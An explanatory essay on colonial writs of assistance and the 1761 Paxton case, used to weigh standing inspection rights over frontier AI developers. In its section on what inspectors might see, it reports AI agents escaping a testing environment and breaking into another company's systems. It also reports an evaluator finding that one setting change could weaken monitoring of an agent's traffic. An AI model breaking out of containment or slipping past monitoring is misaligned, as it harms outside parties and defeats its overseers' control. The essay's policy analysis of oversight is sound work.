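# Writs of assistance and standing inspection rights over AI developers

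## What were writs of assistance, and what would AI inspectors be allowed to do?

Writs of assistance were court documents that ordered officials and subjects to help a British customs officer. In practice, a writ gave the officer lasting authority to search any place for smuggled goods without telling a judge where he meant to search or why. Boston merchants challenged the writs in court in 1761 and lost. Continued colonial resistance to the writs helped bring about the Fourth Amendment to the United States Constitution, which limits government searches.

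Lawmakers are now deciding how closely to watch frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. One option is a standing inspection right, a continuing legal power to enter, observe or demand access without fresh permission each time. Without stated limits on place, subject, time or use, that right would give blanket access, much like a writ of assistance. The objection to customs searches under those writs might therefore also apply to what a regulator can see inside an AI company. How similar the two powers are depends on what a customs officer could do with a writ and what an AI inspector would get to see.

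### How a writ worked

Charles Paxton, a customs surveyor at Boston, obtained a writ in August 1755. John Adams, then a young lawyer, copied out Paxton's petition and the writ in *Adams' Minutes of the Argument*.

Paxton applied to the Superior Court of Massachusetts because a provincial law of 1699 had given it the powers of the Exchequer, the English court that dealt with the king's revenue and sealed such writs. His petition named no smuggler, cargo or address. He stated that he held the office of surveyor and could not fully carry it out without a writ. Getting a writ was even easier in England, where the customs commissioners applied to a clerk of the Exchequer, who made it out "without any affidavit or order of the court", according to a report from London reproduced in the Massachusetts Historical Society's *Legal Papers of John Adams, volume 2*.

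The writ was a command in the king's name to every justice of the peace, sheriff and constable in the province, and to all the king's other officers and subjects. They had to let in Paxton and his deputies and servants, and help them when asked. He could board any ship in the port by day or night, but he could enter vaults, cellars, warehouses, shops "or other Places" only in the daytime, and only with a constable or other public officer who lived nearby. Once inside, he could open any trunk, chest, box or pack in which he suspected hidden goods. If anyone resisted, the Act of Parliament behind the writ allowed him to break open doors as well as chests.

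Under an Act of 1702, a writ of assistance stayed in force until six months after the death of the king or queen in whose name the court had issued it. George II died in October 1760, so the customs officers needed new writs, and their applications led to the court case of 1761. An officer did not have to make a "return", a report to the court on what he had done under the writ.

Officers did face some checks, but these did not require a judge to approve each search beforehand. In England, the Massachusetts Historical Society's editors write, senior customs men ordinarily wanted the same information and probable cause (roughly, good grounds for suspicion) that a justice would have demanded for an ordinary search warrant. This depended on the habits of the customs service. An officer who searched and found nothing could also have to pay damages for trespass, but that check came only after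 the search.

### The Acts of 1660, 1662 and 1696

Parliament began with a much narrower search law. In September 1660 a London merchant named James Haberthwaite shut his doors against officers looking for smuggled Spanish tobacco. The House of Commons took up a search bill the same day, and the king approved it within the week. *Early Parliamentary Legislation on Writs of Assistance* (Frese, 1951) connects the resulting Act to the Spanish tobacco trade.

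Under the 1660 Act, someone first had to swear before the Lord Treasurer, a judge of the Exchequer or the chief magistrate of the port that goods had come ashore without payment of duty. That official could then issue a warrant to enter a house where the goods were suspected to be. The search had to take place by day, with a sheriff, justice or constable present, and within a month of the supposed offence. If the information was false, the householder could sue the informer for full damages.

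The Act of Frauds of 1662 introduced the writ of assistance for customs searches. The name already belonged to a different document, which helped a successful litigant get the sheriff's aid in collecting a debt or taking possession of property. The Act allowed anyone holding a writ of assistance under the Exchequer's seal to enter "any House Shop Cellar Ware-house or Room or other place" in the daytime with a local officer. The clause did not require an oath, set a one-month limit or provide damages for false information.

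It is uncertain whether Parliament meant to drop those safeguards. Frese thinks it probably did not, and that the writ was supposed to be the 1660 warrant under another name. Parliament kept renewing the 1660 Act, which would have had little point if officers already held a wider power. In the same session, the House of Lords fought hard over bills to search for weapons and unlicensed books because the lords did not want searchers in their own houses, but no record survives of them objecting to the customs writ. The Massachusetts Historical Society's editors find this evidence inconclusive, and conclude that nobody can now determine what Parliament intended. The older Act let local magistrates issue warrants, so it may have stayed useful alongside the new one, and the same Parliament authorized searches of shops for bad leather, yarn and cloth without a special warrant.

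In practice, the Exchequer seems to have been using a Latin form of writ that gave unlimited powers of search by 1685, and Paxton's writ was an English translation of it.

A third Act, in 1696, gave customs officers in the colonies the same powers as their counterparts in England, including the power to enter houses and warehouses. It did not mention the writ by name or identify a colonial court that could issue one. In Massachusetts the governor, William Shirley, at first issued general warrants to customs officers himself. Thomas Hutchinson, later the colony's chief justice, pointed out that this was illegal, and Shirley sent the officers to the Superior Court. After Paxton, seven more officers obtained writs there by 1760.

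By 1767, writs of assistance had been on the statute book for a century and in use in Boston for twelve years. That year Parliament passed the Townshend Act, which is often mistaken for their origin. The Act reaffirmed the writs for the colonies and confirmed that each colony's highest court could grant them.

### General warrants, special warrants and the Fourth Amendment

The 1660 warrant was a special warrant, meaning that it authorized a search of one named place and was granted on sworn information. A general warrant authorizes a search or arrest without naming the place, person or thing, or without sworn suspicion. The writ of assistance was general on both counts. The officer could look only for prohibited goods or goods on which duty was unpaid, but this stated purpose did not make the writ special, because he could look for them anywhere. An AI inspection law confined to "safety"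 would also have a stated purpose, but could still let the inspector choose every company, file and room.

English lawyers had doubts about general warrants well before the Boston case. William Hawkins, whose treatise on criminal law the merchants' side cited, thought a general warrant to search for stolen goods looked illegal on its face. A justice could not sign a blank arrest warrant and leave a constable to fill in the name. Hawkins reasoned that a general search warrant was worse because it might have the effect of "an Hundred blank Warrants".

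The Fourth Amendment, ratified in 1791, has two clauses. The first forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures" of people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects", with or without a warrant. The second allows warrants only on "probable cause", backed by "Oath or affirmation". Each warrant must also "particularly" describe the place to be searched and the people or things the officer may seize, a requirement lawyers call particularity.

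Paxton's writ would fail every requirement of the Fourth Amendment's second clause. That clause might never apply to an AI inspection law, because a legislature can give inspectors a right of entry by statute without requiring a warrant. A company that objected would then have to argue under the first clause that the inspection was unreasonable. The amendment does not define "unreasonable" or state when a search needs a warrant. Most of the modern law of inspection is an attempt to fill those two gaps.

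### What an AI inspector might see

Access to an AI developer can range from receiving written reports to placing an inspector in its offices. The mildest form is a report that the company writes and files. California, for example, requires frontier developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Such reports show only what the company has included, on subjects the law has defined in advance. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that California's incident-reporting rules did not cover the break-in because they define a reportable incident narrowly.

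If inspectors can demand documents, they choose what to examine instead of the developer. They might ask for internal test results, incident reports or training plans. People write these documents for colleagues, so they contain admissions and tentative worries as well as trade secrets. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. A document may also reach people the inspector did not intend to see it. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach.

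The next permission is to query a model, which specialists call black-box access. The inspector types inputs and studies the outputs. This carries risks, even though the public does the same with released models. Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders have used queries to extract training data, work out hidden characteristics of a model and train imitations of it. The stakes are higher with an unreleased model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) lists lower security risk as a main benefit of giving outsiders no access before release.

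Logs are stored records of what a model and its users did. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) lists prompts, the standing instructions given to the model, and traces of each action an AI agent took and each tool it called. Logs of a company's own agents expose its research and mistakes, while logs of customers' conversations expose the customers, who may have typed in medical questions or a client's contract and will probably never learn that an inspector has read them. A customs officer searching a Boston warehouse might have come across other people's goods, but was unlikely to find the private papers of millions of strangers.

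Model weights are the trained numbers that make up a model, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its maker. Access to the weights, the model's design and its inner workings as it runs is usually called white-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts source code, training data and internal test results in a separate category, "outside-the-box". These labels vary between papers. "Grey-box" access means logs and prompts in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, but in *Frontier AI Auditing* it means a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probabilities it uses to choose words. A statute that granted "grey-box access" without defining it could leave it unclear whether an inspector may read customers' conversations.

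Inspectors who enter offices and data centres can see and hear things that no one has chosen to show them. Charnock and colleagues warn that visitors may overhear conversations, notice systems outside the scope of their review, or hear concerns that staff have never raised with management. In a data centre they would also see the machines and their security arrangements. Although entry ranks near the top for intrusiveness, it can be a safer way than remote access to show an outsider sensitive material. Remote access means sending credentials over the internet, and a thief who stole them might copy the weights or plant a hidden flaw. On site, the company can supply the computers, escort the visitor and check what leaves the building.

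Two visits in 2026 illustrate the range of access inspectors might have. In March one staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its internal agents. The tester found that changing a single setting could make an agent's traffic much less likely to be monitored. METR thought this flaw would be very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure. After the Hugging Face break-in, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They worked on seven questions agreed beforehand and could not query the main model involved, according to Goyal and colleagues, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Like Paxton, these researchers entered the premises, but under far tighter restrictions.

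Evaluators with a permanent desk at a developer have access with no end date. Tom Ough's *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators desks, access badges and the right to publish key findings without editorial control by the company. By mid-October Anthropic had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. Such embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about its release and talk to the people who make them. They can also see developments that nobody anticipated when the arrangement began. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what information these evaluators should have. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers give them whatever they ask for unless there is a specific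 reason to refuse, and tell them that reason.

The desk is the form of access closest to a writ of assistance in how long evaluators can stay and how much they can see. But Anthropic offered it and chose the evaluators. Paxton's writ, by contrast, was compulsory, and ended its commands to the king's subjects with the words "Fail not at your Peril". A regulator's standing right would likewise bind a company that had not invited inspectors.

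## What did the merchants' lawyers argue in 1761?

Paxton's writ, like every other writ of assistance in Massachusetts, was due to lapse in April 1761, six months after the death of George II. News of the king's death reached Boston on December 27, 1760, and the customs officers sought replacements from the Superior Court. This time Thomas Greene and other Boston merchants opposed them and petitioned the court for a hearing. Thomas Lechmere, the surveyor general of the customs, then asked the court to hear him too, and to grant writs to himself and his officers "as usual".

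The dispute is known as Paxton's case because Josiah Quincy Jr., a young lawyer who took notes on its second hearing, called it that. According to the Massachusetts Historical Society's editors, the court was hearing the two rival petitions, not Paxton's application. It therefore had to decide whether it could issue such writs at all.

Both sides had money at stake. Many of the merchants smuggled, and in 1760 William Pitt, who was directing Britain's war with France, ordered colonial governors to stop trade with the enemy. When a court condemned goods that a customs officer had seized, the officer received a third of their value and the governor received another third (Farrell, 2014, *The Child Independence is Born*).

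James Otis argued for the merchants against Jeremiah Gridley, Boston's most distinguished lawyer, who had trained him and now represented the Crown. Otis said he had resigned as the colony's acting advocate general because he would not defend the writs. His enemies blamed a family grudge. The new governor, Francis Bernard, had just made Thomas Hutchinson chief justice, although earlier governors had promised Otis's father a seat on the court. Farrell thinks there is too little evidence to determine Otis's motive. Oxenbridge Thacher also spoke against the writs, though the historian M. H. Smith thinks he may have appeared as a neutral adviser to the judges.

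The hearing opened on February 24, 1761, before five judges, with Hutchinson presiding. John Adams, then 25, took notes in court and later expanded them into the far more eloquent version published as *Adams' "Abstract of the Argument"*.

### Gridley's case for the Crown

Gridley argued from statutes. The Act of 1662 let anyone holding an Exchequer writ of assistance search houses, and the Act of 1696 gave customs officers in the colonies the same powers and "like assistance". A writ from the English Exchequer had no force in Massachusetts, so the officers could get that assistance only from a court there. The provincial law of 1699 had given the Superior Court the Exchequer's powers. Gridley also pointed out that Parliament had listed writs of assistance among the legal documents that stayed valid for six months after a monarch's death, which suggested that they were lawful and routine.

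None of these laws set out the wording of a writ. For that, Gridley relied on a handbook of Exchequer practice by William Brown, which contained a general writ. He stressed that a chief justice had put his name to the book, but the Massachusetts Historical Society's editors note that this was only the standard permission to print.

His other argument was necessity. In Adams's fuller version, Gridley admitted that the writ took away "the common privileges of Englishmen". But he argued that customs revenue paid for the fleets and armies that kept the nation safe, and that officers could already break into houses to catch thieves and murderers, who were a smaller danger. He added that Massachusetts let its own tax collectors seize a man's goods, or jail him, for a debt that no court had examined, and that people who accepted this could hardly call the writ intolerable. He also said that the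 privacy of the house protected a man against his fellow subjects, not against the king.

### Thacher on the court's powers

Thacher made a narrower argument. He had searched the old collections of writs and found only two called writs of assistance, both of the older kind used by successful litigants. Brown's handbook had the only example of the kind the customs officers wanted.

Thacher said the "most material Question" was whether a Massachusetts court could follow the Exchequer in issuing the writs. In England the customs officers were the Exchequer's own officers, "under the Eye and Direction" of its judges. At the second hearing, in November, he added that they had to submit accounts to it every week and that it could punish them physically for misconduct. The Superior Court had no such power over the officers in Boston. The writ also didn't require a return, a report to the court on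 how it had been used. If it did, Thacher told the judges, they would "often find a wanton Exercise of their Power".

He also argued that the court had given up the Exchequer's role in 1754, when it refused to hear a kind of lawsuit that the Exchequer accepted. This argument was weaker. The Massachusetts Historical Society's editors think the court had turned down only the Exchequer's equity jurisdiction, its power to give remedies beyond the ordinary common law. Writs of assistance belonged to the Exchequer's revenue work.

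Quincy's notes on the November hearing, reprinted in *Collected Political Writings of James Otis* (2015), contain a better argument, made by Thacher. If officers had a right to the writ, the court could never refuse one, and Thacher thought Parliament could not have intended that. But if the court had a choice, a judge could decide at his own discretion whether a man's house should be broken open, and Thacher said no judge could have that power.

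He also thought it significant that nobody had used the power for some sixty years after the Act of 1696. Hutchinson replied from the bench that governors had often issued such writs, and that this answered the objection even though they had no authority to issue them. This was a strange reply, because it used an unlawful practice to show that a lawful power had been in use.

Better supervision by the court would have met much of Thacher's objection. Otis objected to the writ itself.

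### Otis's objections

Otis was willing to let customs officers search houses with a special warrant, which he said even an officer looking for evidence of a felony needed. In Adams's courtroom notes, Otis accepts that the privacy of the house may give way "For flagrant Crimes, and in Cases of great public Necessity". He answered Gridley that necessity could justify a search, but not letting the officer choose which house to search.

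The writ named no place, so an officer could enter any house he liked. In Adams's fuller version of the speech, Otis said this put "the liberty of every man in the hands of every petty officer". He pointed out that older handbooks for justices of the peace included general warrants to search suspected houses, while newer ones had only special warrants.

A writ of assistance also let an officer decide for himself whether his suspicions justified a search, without swearing an oath. To get a special warrant, he had to tell a magistrate under oath what he suspected and why, and the magistrate could turn him down.

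Like Thacher, Otis complained that the writ required no return. He cited a 1700 case in which the English chief justice, John Holt, held that an officer could not use a writ as a defense unless he had first shown the court that he had done his duty under it. Without a return, the judges had no routine way to learn which houses an officer had searched, or why.

Otis also called the writ perpetual. An ordinary writ ended when it had served its purpose, but writs of assistance, he said, "live forever". He was exaggerating, since the hearing was held only because the old writs were about to lapse. Still, an officer could keep using one for the rest of a king's reign.

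A writ also gave power to people the court had not approved. Paxton's extended to his deputies and servants, and in the fuller version of the speech Otis protested that even "menial servants" could now lord it over householders. He said that one officer, Pew, had signed his writ over to another, Ware, so the judges had no say in who held it. Otis also claimed that anyone could apply for a writ, because the Act of 1662 referred to "any person or persons" authorized by one. That claim probably went too far, as the Massachusetts Historical Society's editors point to another section of the Act that let only authorized people seize goods.

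Otis cited Ware again to show how an officer could use the writ for revenge. Justice of the Peace Walley had summoned Ware for swearing or for breaking the Sabbath laws. Ware let Walley finish, said he would show him "a little of my power", and searched Walley's house from attic to cellar. He then did the same to the constable who had brought him in.

The story may not be accurate. Adams's courtroom notes have only a few words on it, and the editors found no documents to support it or the tale of the transferred writ. They also found that Paxton, not Ware, took over Pew's post in Boston. But Otis needed only to show that the writ made such a search possible. An officer who had to swear to his suspicions before a magistrate would have found it harder to take revenge this way.

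All these complaints were based on the privacy of the home. Otis said that a man who kept the peace was "as secure in his House, as a Prince in his Castle", whatever debts he owed. The writ also covered shops and warehouses, but Otis said much less about those. Anyone applying his argument to an AI company's offices has to account for that difference.

To get around the Acts of Parliament, Otis first asked the judges to interpret them narrowly. General warrants were disfavored at common law, he said, so the court should assume that Parliament had meant special ones. He then argued, more boldly, that even if the Acts did authorize a general writ, "an Act against the Constitution is void" and the courts must let it fall into disuse.

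For this he relied on *Bonham's Case* (1610), in which the English judge Edward Coke wrote that the common law would "controul" an Act that was "against Common Right and Reason". The editors report that most modern scholars think Coke was explaining how to interpret a statute, not claiming a power to strike one down. By 1761 most English lawyers accepted that Parliament was supreme. So did Hutchinson, who told a grand jury in 1769 that it was not for those who carried out the law to ask "whether it is constitutional or not". Otis also still regarded Parliament as supreme. He expected it to accept the judges' correction voluntarily, and did not go as far as the modern American view that a court can overrule the legislature.

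The narrow reading was the stronger of Otis's two arguments. Horace Gray, who studied the court records in the nineteenth century, thought the ordinary rules for interpreting statutes made Otis's conclusion "inevitable". But Gray concluded, in the appendix excerpted as *Writs Of Assistance*, that a colonial court could hardly have refused the writs when English courts had not yet condemned general warrants.

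### Why the court waited, then granted the writs

The judges did not rule in February. Hutchinson later wrote that if they had, it was "uncertain on which side it would have been". Some of the judges doubted whether England still used general writs. According to Farrell, Smith traces these doubts at least partly to an article in the *London Magazine* of March 1760, which was circulating in Massachusetts. The article's author believed that the Exchequer had never granted a writ of assistance without sworn information, which would mean that Gridley was asking for more power than English officers had.

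Hutchinson wrote to William Bollan, who had represented Massachusetts in London, to ask whether the Exchequer issued these writs without special information, or without limiting them to particular houses or goods. In June Bollan sent back a copy of the English writ and confirmed that clerks issued it on request. His reply settled what the practice was, but not whether it was lawful. Otis had already suggested in February that the practice might be the work of "some ignorant Clerk of the Exchequer".

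The court heard the case again on November 18, and the argument lasted all day and into the evening. Otis argued that the writ was unconstitutional even in England, but Quincy was out of the room for most of the speech, so little of it survives. Robert Auchmuty, who had joined Gridley, told the judges that they "cannot regard Consequences, but must follow Law". Gridley argued that what was law in England was law in Massachusetts. He also argued that the writ protected householders, because the officer had to bring a constable, who would watch him.

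The judges ruled immediately and unanimously for the customs officers. Farrell thinks Bollan's reply had already decided the matter, making the second hearing a formality. Paxton received the first of the new writs on December 2.

Hutchinson also gave a practical reason for preferring general writs. If officers needed sworn information for each search, he wrote, they would rarely get it, because "no informer would expose himself to the rage of the people". This was a serious concern, since smugglers had plenty of friends in Boston and officers could not search if nobody dared to inform. A regulator who could inspect an AI company only after an employee came forward might have a milder version of the same problem.

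### The bill of 1762

The losing side turned to the legislature. Boston had elected Otis to the Massachusetts House of Representatives in May 1761, and Bell (2011), in *Writs of Assistance as a Legislative Matter*, thinks Otis almost certainly took a leading part in writing the bill that followed. The bill would have turned the writ of assistance into a special warrant. An officer would have had to swear that he had information about a breach of the trade laws and believed or knew it to be true. The court or justice would then have recorded the oath, the informer's name and the place to be searched.

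The writ did not have to name the informer, but the justice's records did. Bell notes that many justices belonged to the same social circles as the merchants who disliked customs searches. An informer could not count on staying anonymous, so the bill did not address Hutchinson's worry.

Both houses had approved the bill by early 1762. They had already cut the judges' salaries to protest the ruling. Governor Bernard asked Hutchinson, who was both lieutenant governor and chief justice, for advice. Hutchinson told him that the bill would nullify the court's decision. Bernard vetoed it, and the legislature could not override him.

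An essay in the *Boston Gazette* of January 4, 1762, probably by Otis, made the public case against the writs. The writer said he wanted smuggling "totally suppress'd", provided the other colonies had to obey the same rules. He also disputed the argument that a householder could always sue for damages after a bad search. He asked whether people must spend their lives going to court for redress, and pointed out that an officer could insult a family in ways for which the law offered no remedy.

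### How far to trust John Adams

The notes Adams took in the courtroom are the best evidence for the February hearing. They fill only a few pages and include almost nothing of Gridley's opening speech, but they cover most of the objections to the writ, namely that it named no place, required no oath, required no return and had no expiry. They also record Otis's defence of the home and his claim that an unconstitutional Act was void.

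Adams had probably finished the fuller version by April 3, 1761, when he showed a summary of the arguments to Quincy's father, Colonel Josiah Quincy. The colonel was impressed but suspicious, saying, "Gridley did not use that Language." No copy in Adams's handwriting survives, so modern editors have pieced the text together from other people's copies and printed versions.

The Massachusetts Historical Society's editors find that Gridley's and Thacher's speeches follow the notes closely, while Otis's shows "artistic license". They do not doubt that Otis said everything Adams attributed to him, and much more, but they think Adams cut legal detail and added fervour until the speech became "a minor work of political propaganda". Otis's opening, in which he says he despises a fee, appears only in this version.

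Adams's later account is the most famous and the least reliable. On March 29, 1817, fifty-six years after the hearing, he wrote to his former clerk William Tudor that "Then and there the child Independance was born". In the same letter he wrongly recalled that Stephen Sewall, the previous chief justice, heard the February argument, although Sewall had died the September before. A year later he recalled Otis attacking Britain's trade laws for four or five hours. The courtroom notes contain one brief remark on the subject, about iron manufacture and a proposal to send American horses to England for shoeing. The editors think Adams credited Otis with every argument against Parliament that the colonists developed over the following decade.

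Adams also had a motive to exaggerate. *John Adams Sums Up* (Bell, 2011) explains that Adams wanted the credit for starting the Revolution to go to Massachusetts rather than Virginia, whose Patrick Henry had attacked the Stamp Act in 1765. But Adams held this view long before his old age, telling his wife in July 1776 that he had always considered the argument over the writs the start of the quarrel with Britain.

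Historians disagree about how much of this to accept. The Massachusetts Historical Society's editors set the late letters aside and reconstruct the legal arguments from the courtroom notes and other records. Smith also uses sources other than Adams's memory, such as the *London Magazine*, to explain the judges' doubts. Farrell thinks most historians have dismissed the late recollections too quickly. But Gray argued in *Writs of Assistance* that if Otis had denied Parliament's authority over the colonies, the people reporting the case at the time would hardly have left it out.

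Bell, in *The Boston Gazette Spin on Writs of Assistance* (2011), found few signs that newspapers outside Massachusetts took an interest in the hearing. Adams's version of the speech did not appear in print until April 1773, in the *Massachusetts Spy*.

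## What did the 1767 Act change?

The 1761 ruling gave Boston's customs officers their writs, but it did not make searching any easier. On September 24, 1766, customs comptroller Benjamin Hallowell, deputy collector William Sheaffe and county sheriff Stephen Greenleaf went to the house of Daniel Malcom, a merchant and sea captain in Boston's North End. They wanted to search the cellar for brandy and wine that Malcom had allegedly smuggled ashore, according to Boston 1775's *Capt. Daniel Malcom, Brandy, Wine, and Punch* (2024).

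Hallowell had a writ of assistance. Malcom let the officers look around but refused to unlock part of the cellar. According to When and Where in Boston's *Daniel Malcom resists an attempt by a customs official*, Malcom brandished two pistols, possibly unloaded, and threatened to blow the official's brains out.

The officers left and came back with a special warrant. By then Malcom had locked the house and a crowd had gathered. Officials estimated it at 300 or more, while Malcom's supporters counted about 50, mostly boys. *The Writs Were Ordered to Be Issued* (Bell, 2011) reports that no justice of the peace would help the officers. They could search only by day, so they gave up at dark.

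Otis had been willing to accept special warrants, but outside Malcom's house one got the officers no further than the writ had.

### The law officers' opinions

A question from Connecticut had already raised doubts about the writs in England. In the spring of 1766 the customs collector at New London wanted a writ, and the king's attorney there took the matter to the colony's judges. They noticed that the Act of 1662 required the seal of the English Court of Exchequer, and that Connecticut had no law of its own on writs. They were "at a great Loss" and decided nothing. The customs commissioners in London then asked the attorney general, William De Grey, whether colonial officers needed a writ to search a house and, if so, which court could issue it.

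De Grey's reply of October 17, 1766, was worse than the commissioners could have expected. Smith (1984) reconstructs the reasoning in *Origins of Writ of Assistance Search in England*. The Act of 1696 gave colonial officers the same power to search houses as English officers, so they too needed a writ under the Exchequer's seal. But the Exchequer did not send its orders to the colonies, so colonial officers could never get one and had no lawful power to search houses.

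This left part of the 1696 Act with no effect. Smith points out that judges traditionally interpreted statutes to cure the problem Parliament had in mind, and De Grey could have done the same.

On October 31 the commissioners recommended a new law. The Treasury had received reports of the scene outside Malcom's house and wanted to punish him instead. On February 6, 1767, De Grey and the solicitor general advised that nobody could sue or prosecute Malcom, because the writ "was not in this case a legal Authority".

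The Treasury tried again eight days later, arguing, as Gridley had in 1761, that a provincial law gave the Massachusetts court the Exchequer's powers. Smith found no record of a reply, and suspects that the law officers did not want a Boston jury to side with Malcom. The Massachusetts Historical Society's editors agree that the opinions never directly addressed whether the court had those powers.

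Although the merchants had lost in Boston, the Crown's own lawyers now thought the writs had no legal force there. Like Thacher, they based this on the limits of the court's powers, and they raised no objection to general searches.

### The clause on writs

Parliament dealt with the problem in section 10 of the Townshend Revenue Act, which took effect on November 20, 1767. The section covered writs that allowed customs officers in the American colonies to search houses, shops, cellars and any other building for smuggled goods. According to the text in HistoryCentral's *Townshend Revenue Act*, these writs "shall and may be granted by the said superior or supreme court of justice" in each colony.

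The clause presented this as a clarification, needed because the 1696 Act had not named a court and it was therefore "doubted" whether officers could legally enter houses. Smith calls this a fib because the law officers had no doubt. He thinks the draftsman was protecting customs officers from lawsuits. If the Act had admitted that earlier searches were illegal, every Massachusetts householder whose house officers had searched might have claimed damages.

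The Act also changed what officers could look for. The Act of 1662 covered goods "prohibited and uncustomed", which on a strict reading meant goods that were both banned and untaxed. The new clause used "or" instead of "and". This mattered because the 1767 Act also put duties on tea, glass, paper and other goods shipped from Britain. These goods were legal to import, so under the old wording an officer arguably could not have used a writ to search for tea whose owner had evaded the duty.

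Section 10 did not specify whether a writ had to be general or whether a court could limit it to one building and one sworn suspicion, which was the point Otis had fought over. Smith is certain that Parliament meant general writs and that it should have written this into the Act.

The Pennsylvania lawyer John Dickinson attacked the clause in his *Letters from a Farmer in Pennsylvania*, which newspapers across the colonies printed in 1767 and 1768. His main subject was taxation, but he also thought the writs could be used to oppress people. He admitted that the Exchequer granted such writs in England, but said the strongest defenders of English liberty had always considered the power dangerous and contrary to the common law.

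Dickinson was especially worried about the judges. The king could dismiss many colonial judges at will, and the Act set aside money from the new duties for "the administration of justice". Judges who depended on the Crown for their jobs and on customs revenue for their pay would find it hard to refuse a customs officer.

### How the colonial courts responded

A new board of customs commissioners in Boston set out to get general writs in every colony. One of its five members, Charles Paxton, had obtained the Boston writ of 1755. The commissioners' salaries came from the duties, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *From the Townshend Revenue Act to the Quebec Act, 1767-74*.

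Most of the courts turned the board down. By the summer of 1768 the board was complaining to London, and the Treasury's lawyers put the case to De Grey again. According to their summary, the judges refused because they had no information about "any special occasion" for a writ, and because they thought it unconstitutional to leave one with an officer, who would then have "a discretionary Power" to use it however he thought necessary. This account comes from the losing side, which had no reason to make the judges sound more principled than they were.

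The customs side also complained that an officer who heard about hidden goods would have to apply to the colony's highest court before he could search, and by then the owner could have moved them. Hutchinson had raised a different concern, about frightened informers.

In his second opinion, dated August 20, 1768, De Grey held that the colonial courts "are bound" to issue the writs. He excused the judges because the procedure was new to them, but he could not understand how the chief justice of Pennsylvania, a man "generally well spoken of", had decided that he was "not warranted by Law" to grant one.

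De Grey thought the judges had misunderstood what a writ of assistance was. He believed that an officer's power to search came directly from the Act of Parliament, and that the writ only identified the officer and made it contempt of court to obstruct him. On this theory, a judge had nothing to decide before issuing one. A law that gave AI inspectors a right of entry and an official badge would work in much the same way.

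The 1767 Act described writs "to authorise and impower" officers to enter houses, which made the writ itself seem to grant the power of entry. Smith attributes this to a change in the language. In 1662 a person "authorised" by a writ could simply be someone the writ vouched for. That meaning had died out by 1767, but the draftsman repeated the word and added "impower". Judges read the clause in the English of their own day, took the writ to be a search warrant, and applied the rules for search warrants.

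De Grey also claimed that Parliament had tried requiring sworn information in 1660, found it inconvenient and adopted the writ instead. This account is doubtful because, as Frese notes, Parliament kept the 1660 law in force.

The board printed De Grey's opinion and sent it to the colonies' attorneys general in 1769, asking them to apply again. It also had a standard writ drawn up, with blanks for local details, and printed 300 copies. Smith reports that nothing changed in most of the colonies that later became the United States.

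O. M. Dickerson's study of the writs, which Bell summarises, describes how judges avoided granting them. They put off rulings, lost the paperwork, asked London for advice and ignored it, and wrote to other colonies to ask what their courts had done. Some reworded the writs to make them less general. Boston 1775 (2009) describes these as ways of withholding a writ without openly defying the Crown. Smith finds that plain refusals were at least as common, and that courts might be willing to grant a writ for one specified occasion.

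The results in individual colonies, so far as Smith's records establish them, were these:

| Colony | What its court did |
|---|---|
| Massachusetts | Granted general writs before and after the 1767 Act |
| New Hampshire | Followed Massachusetts in the early 1760s; the customs board still listed it as granting writs in 1772 |
| Connecticut | Made no decision in 1766, because it doubted that it had the power |
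| Pennsylvania | The chief justice refused by 1768, finding no legal warrant for the writ |
| Georgia | Refused, according to the *Boston Gazette* in September 1769 |
| East and West Florida | Refused, according to the same newspaper report; the customs board listed both as granting writs in 1772 |
| Nova Scotia | Hesitated in 1768, then granted general writs |
| Quebec | Had granted a general writ by 1772 |
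| Newfoundland | Probably granted none; local customs men replied that they had no attorney general to make the application |

The *Gazette* claimed that every province except Massachusetts and "Halifax", meaning Nova Scotia, had refused. It was trying to shame the Massachusetts authorities and it overlooked New Hampshire, so its claim about Georgia and the Floridas calls for some caution. The Floridas may simply have changed their minds by 1772.

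In March 1768 Nova Scotia's chief justice, Jonathan Belcher, told the customs house that his court would always be ready to grant writs, but that he had "some Doubt about the Propriety" of letting officers keep them. For the time being the clerk of the court would hold the writs and fill one in whenever an officer applied. Belcher promised to hand them over if he learned that other colonies did so. In April someone in Halifax copied out an English writ and the one the Massachusetts court had issued in 1761, and Smith thinks these copies may have persuaded Belcher.

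### Did Massachusetts stop after Malcom?

People in Boston continued to obtain writs of assistance after the Malcom affair, although some modern accounts describe it as apparently the last time anyone there did. The court's files contain applications from 1762 to 1769, and the Massachusetts Historical Society's editors conclude that the practice continued. De Grey wrote in 1768 that Boston had made "no difficulty" about granting the writ. Hutchinson, still chief justice, approved the draft of the board's standard form, and the board's solicitor sent out a specimen showing how the Massachusetts court had filled in the blanks.

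Massachusetts therefore did issue writs after Malcom's case and after the 1767 Act, but it is much less certain how often officers dared to use them. In November 1772 the Boston town meeting adopted a list of grievances, including that customs men could ransack houses, even bedrooms, whenever they claimed to suspect that goods were untaxed. The meeting also asserted that flagrant abuses had happened often in Boston and other ports. But the town wrote the list to rouse the rest of the province and identified no particular search, so the list is better evidence of the colonists' anger than of how often officers used the writs.

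### Principle or local politics?

Before 1767, a judge could refuse a writ because no law gave his court the power to issue one, as the Connecticut judges suspected. The Act removed that reason, so a judge who still refused had to object to the kind of writ the officers wanted.

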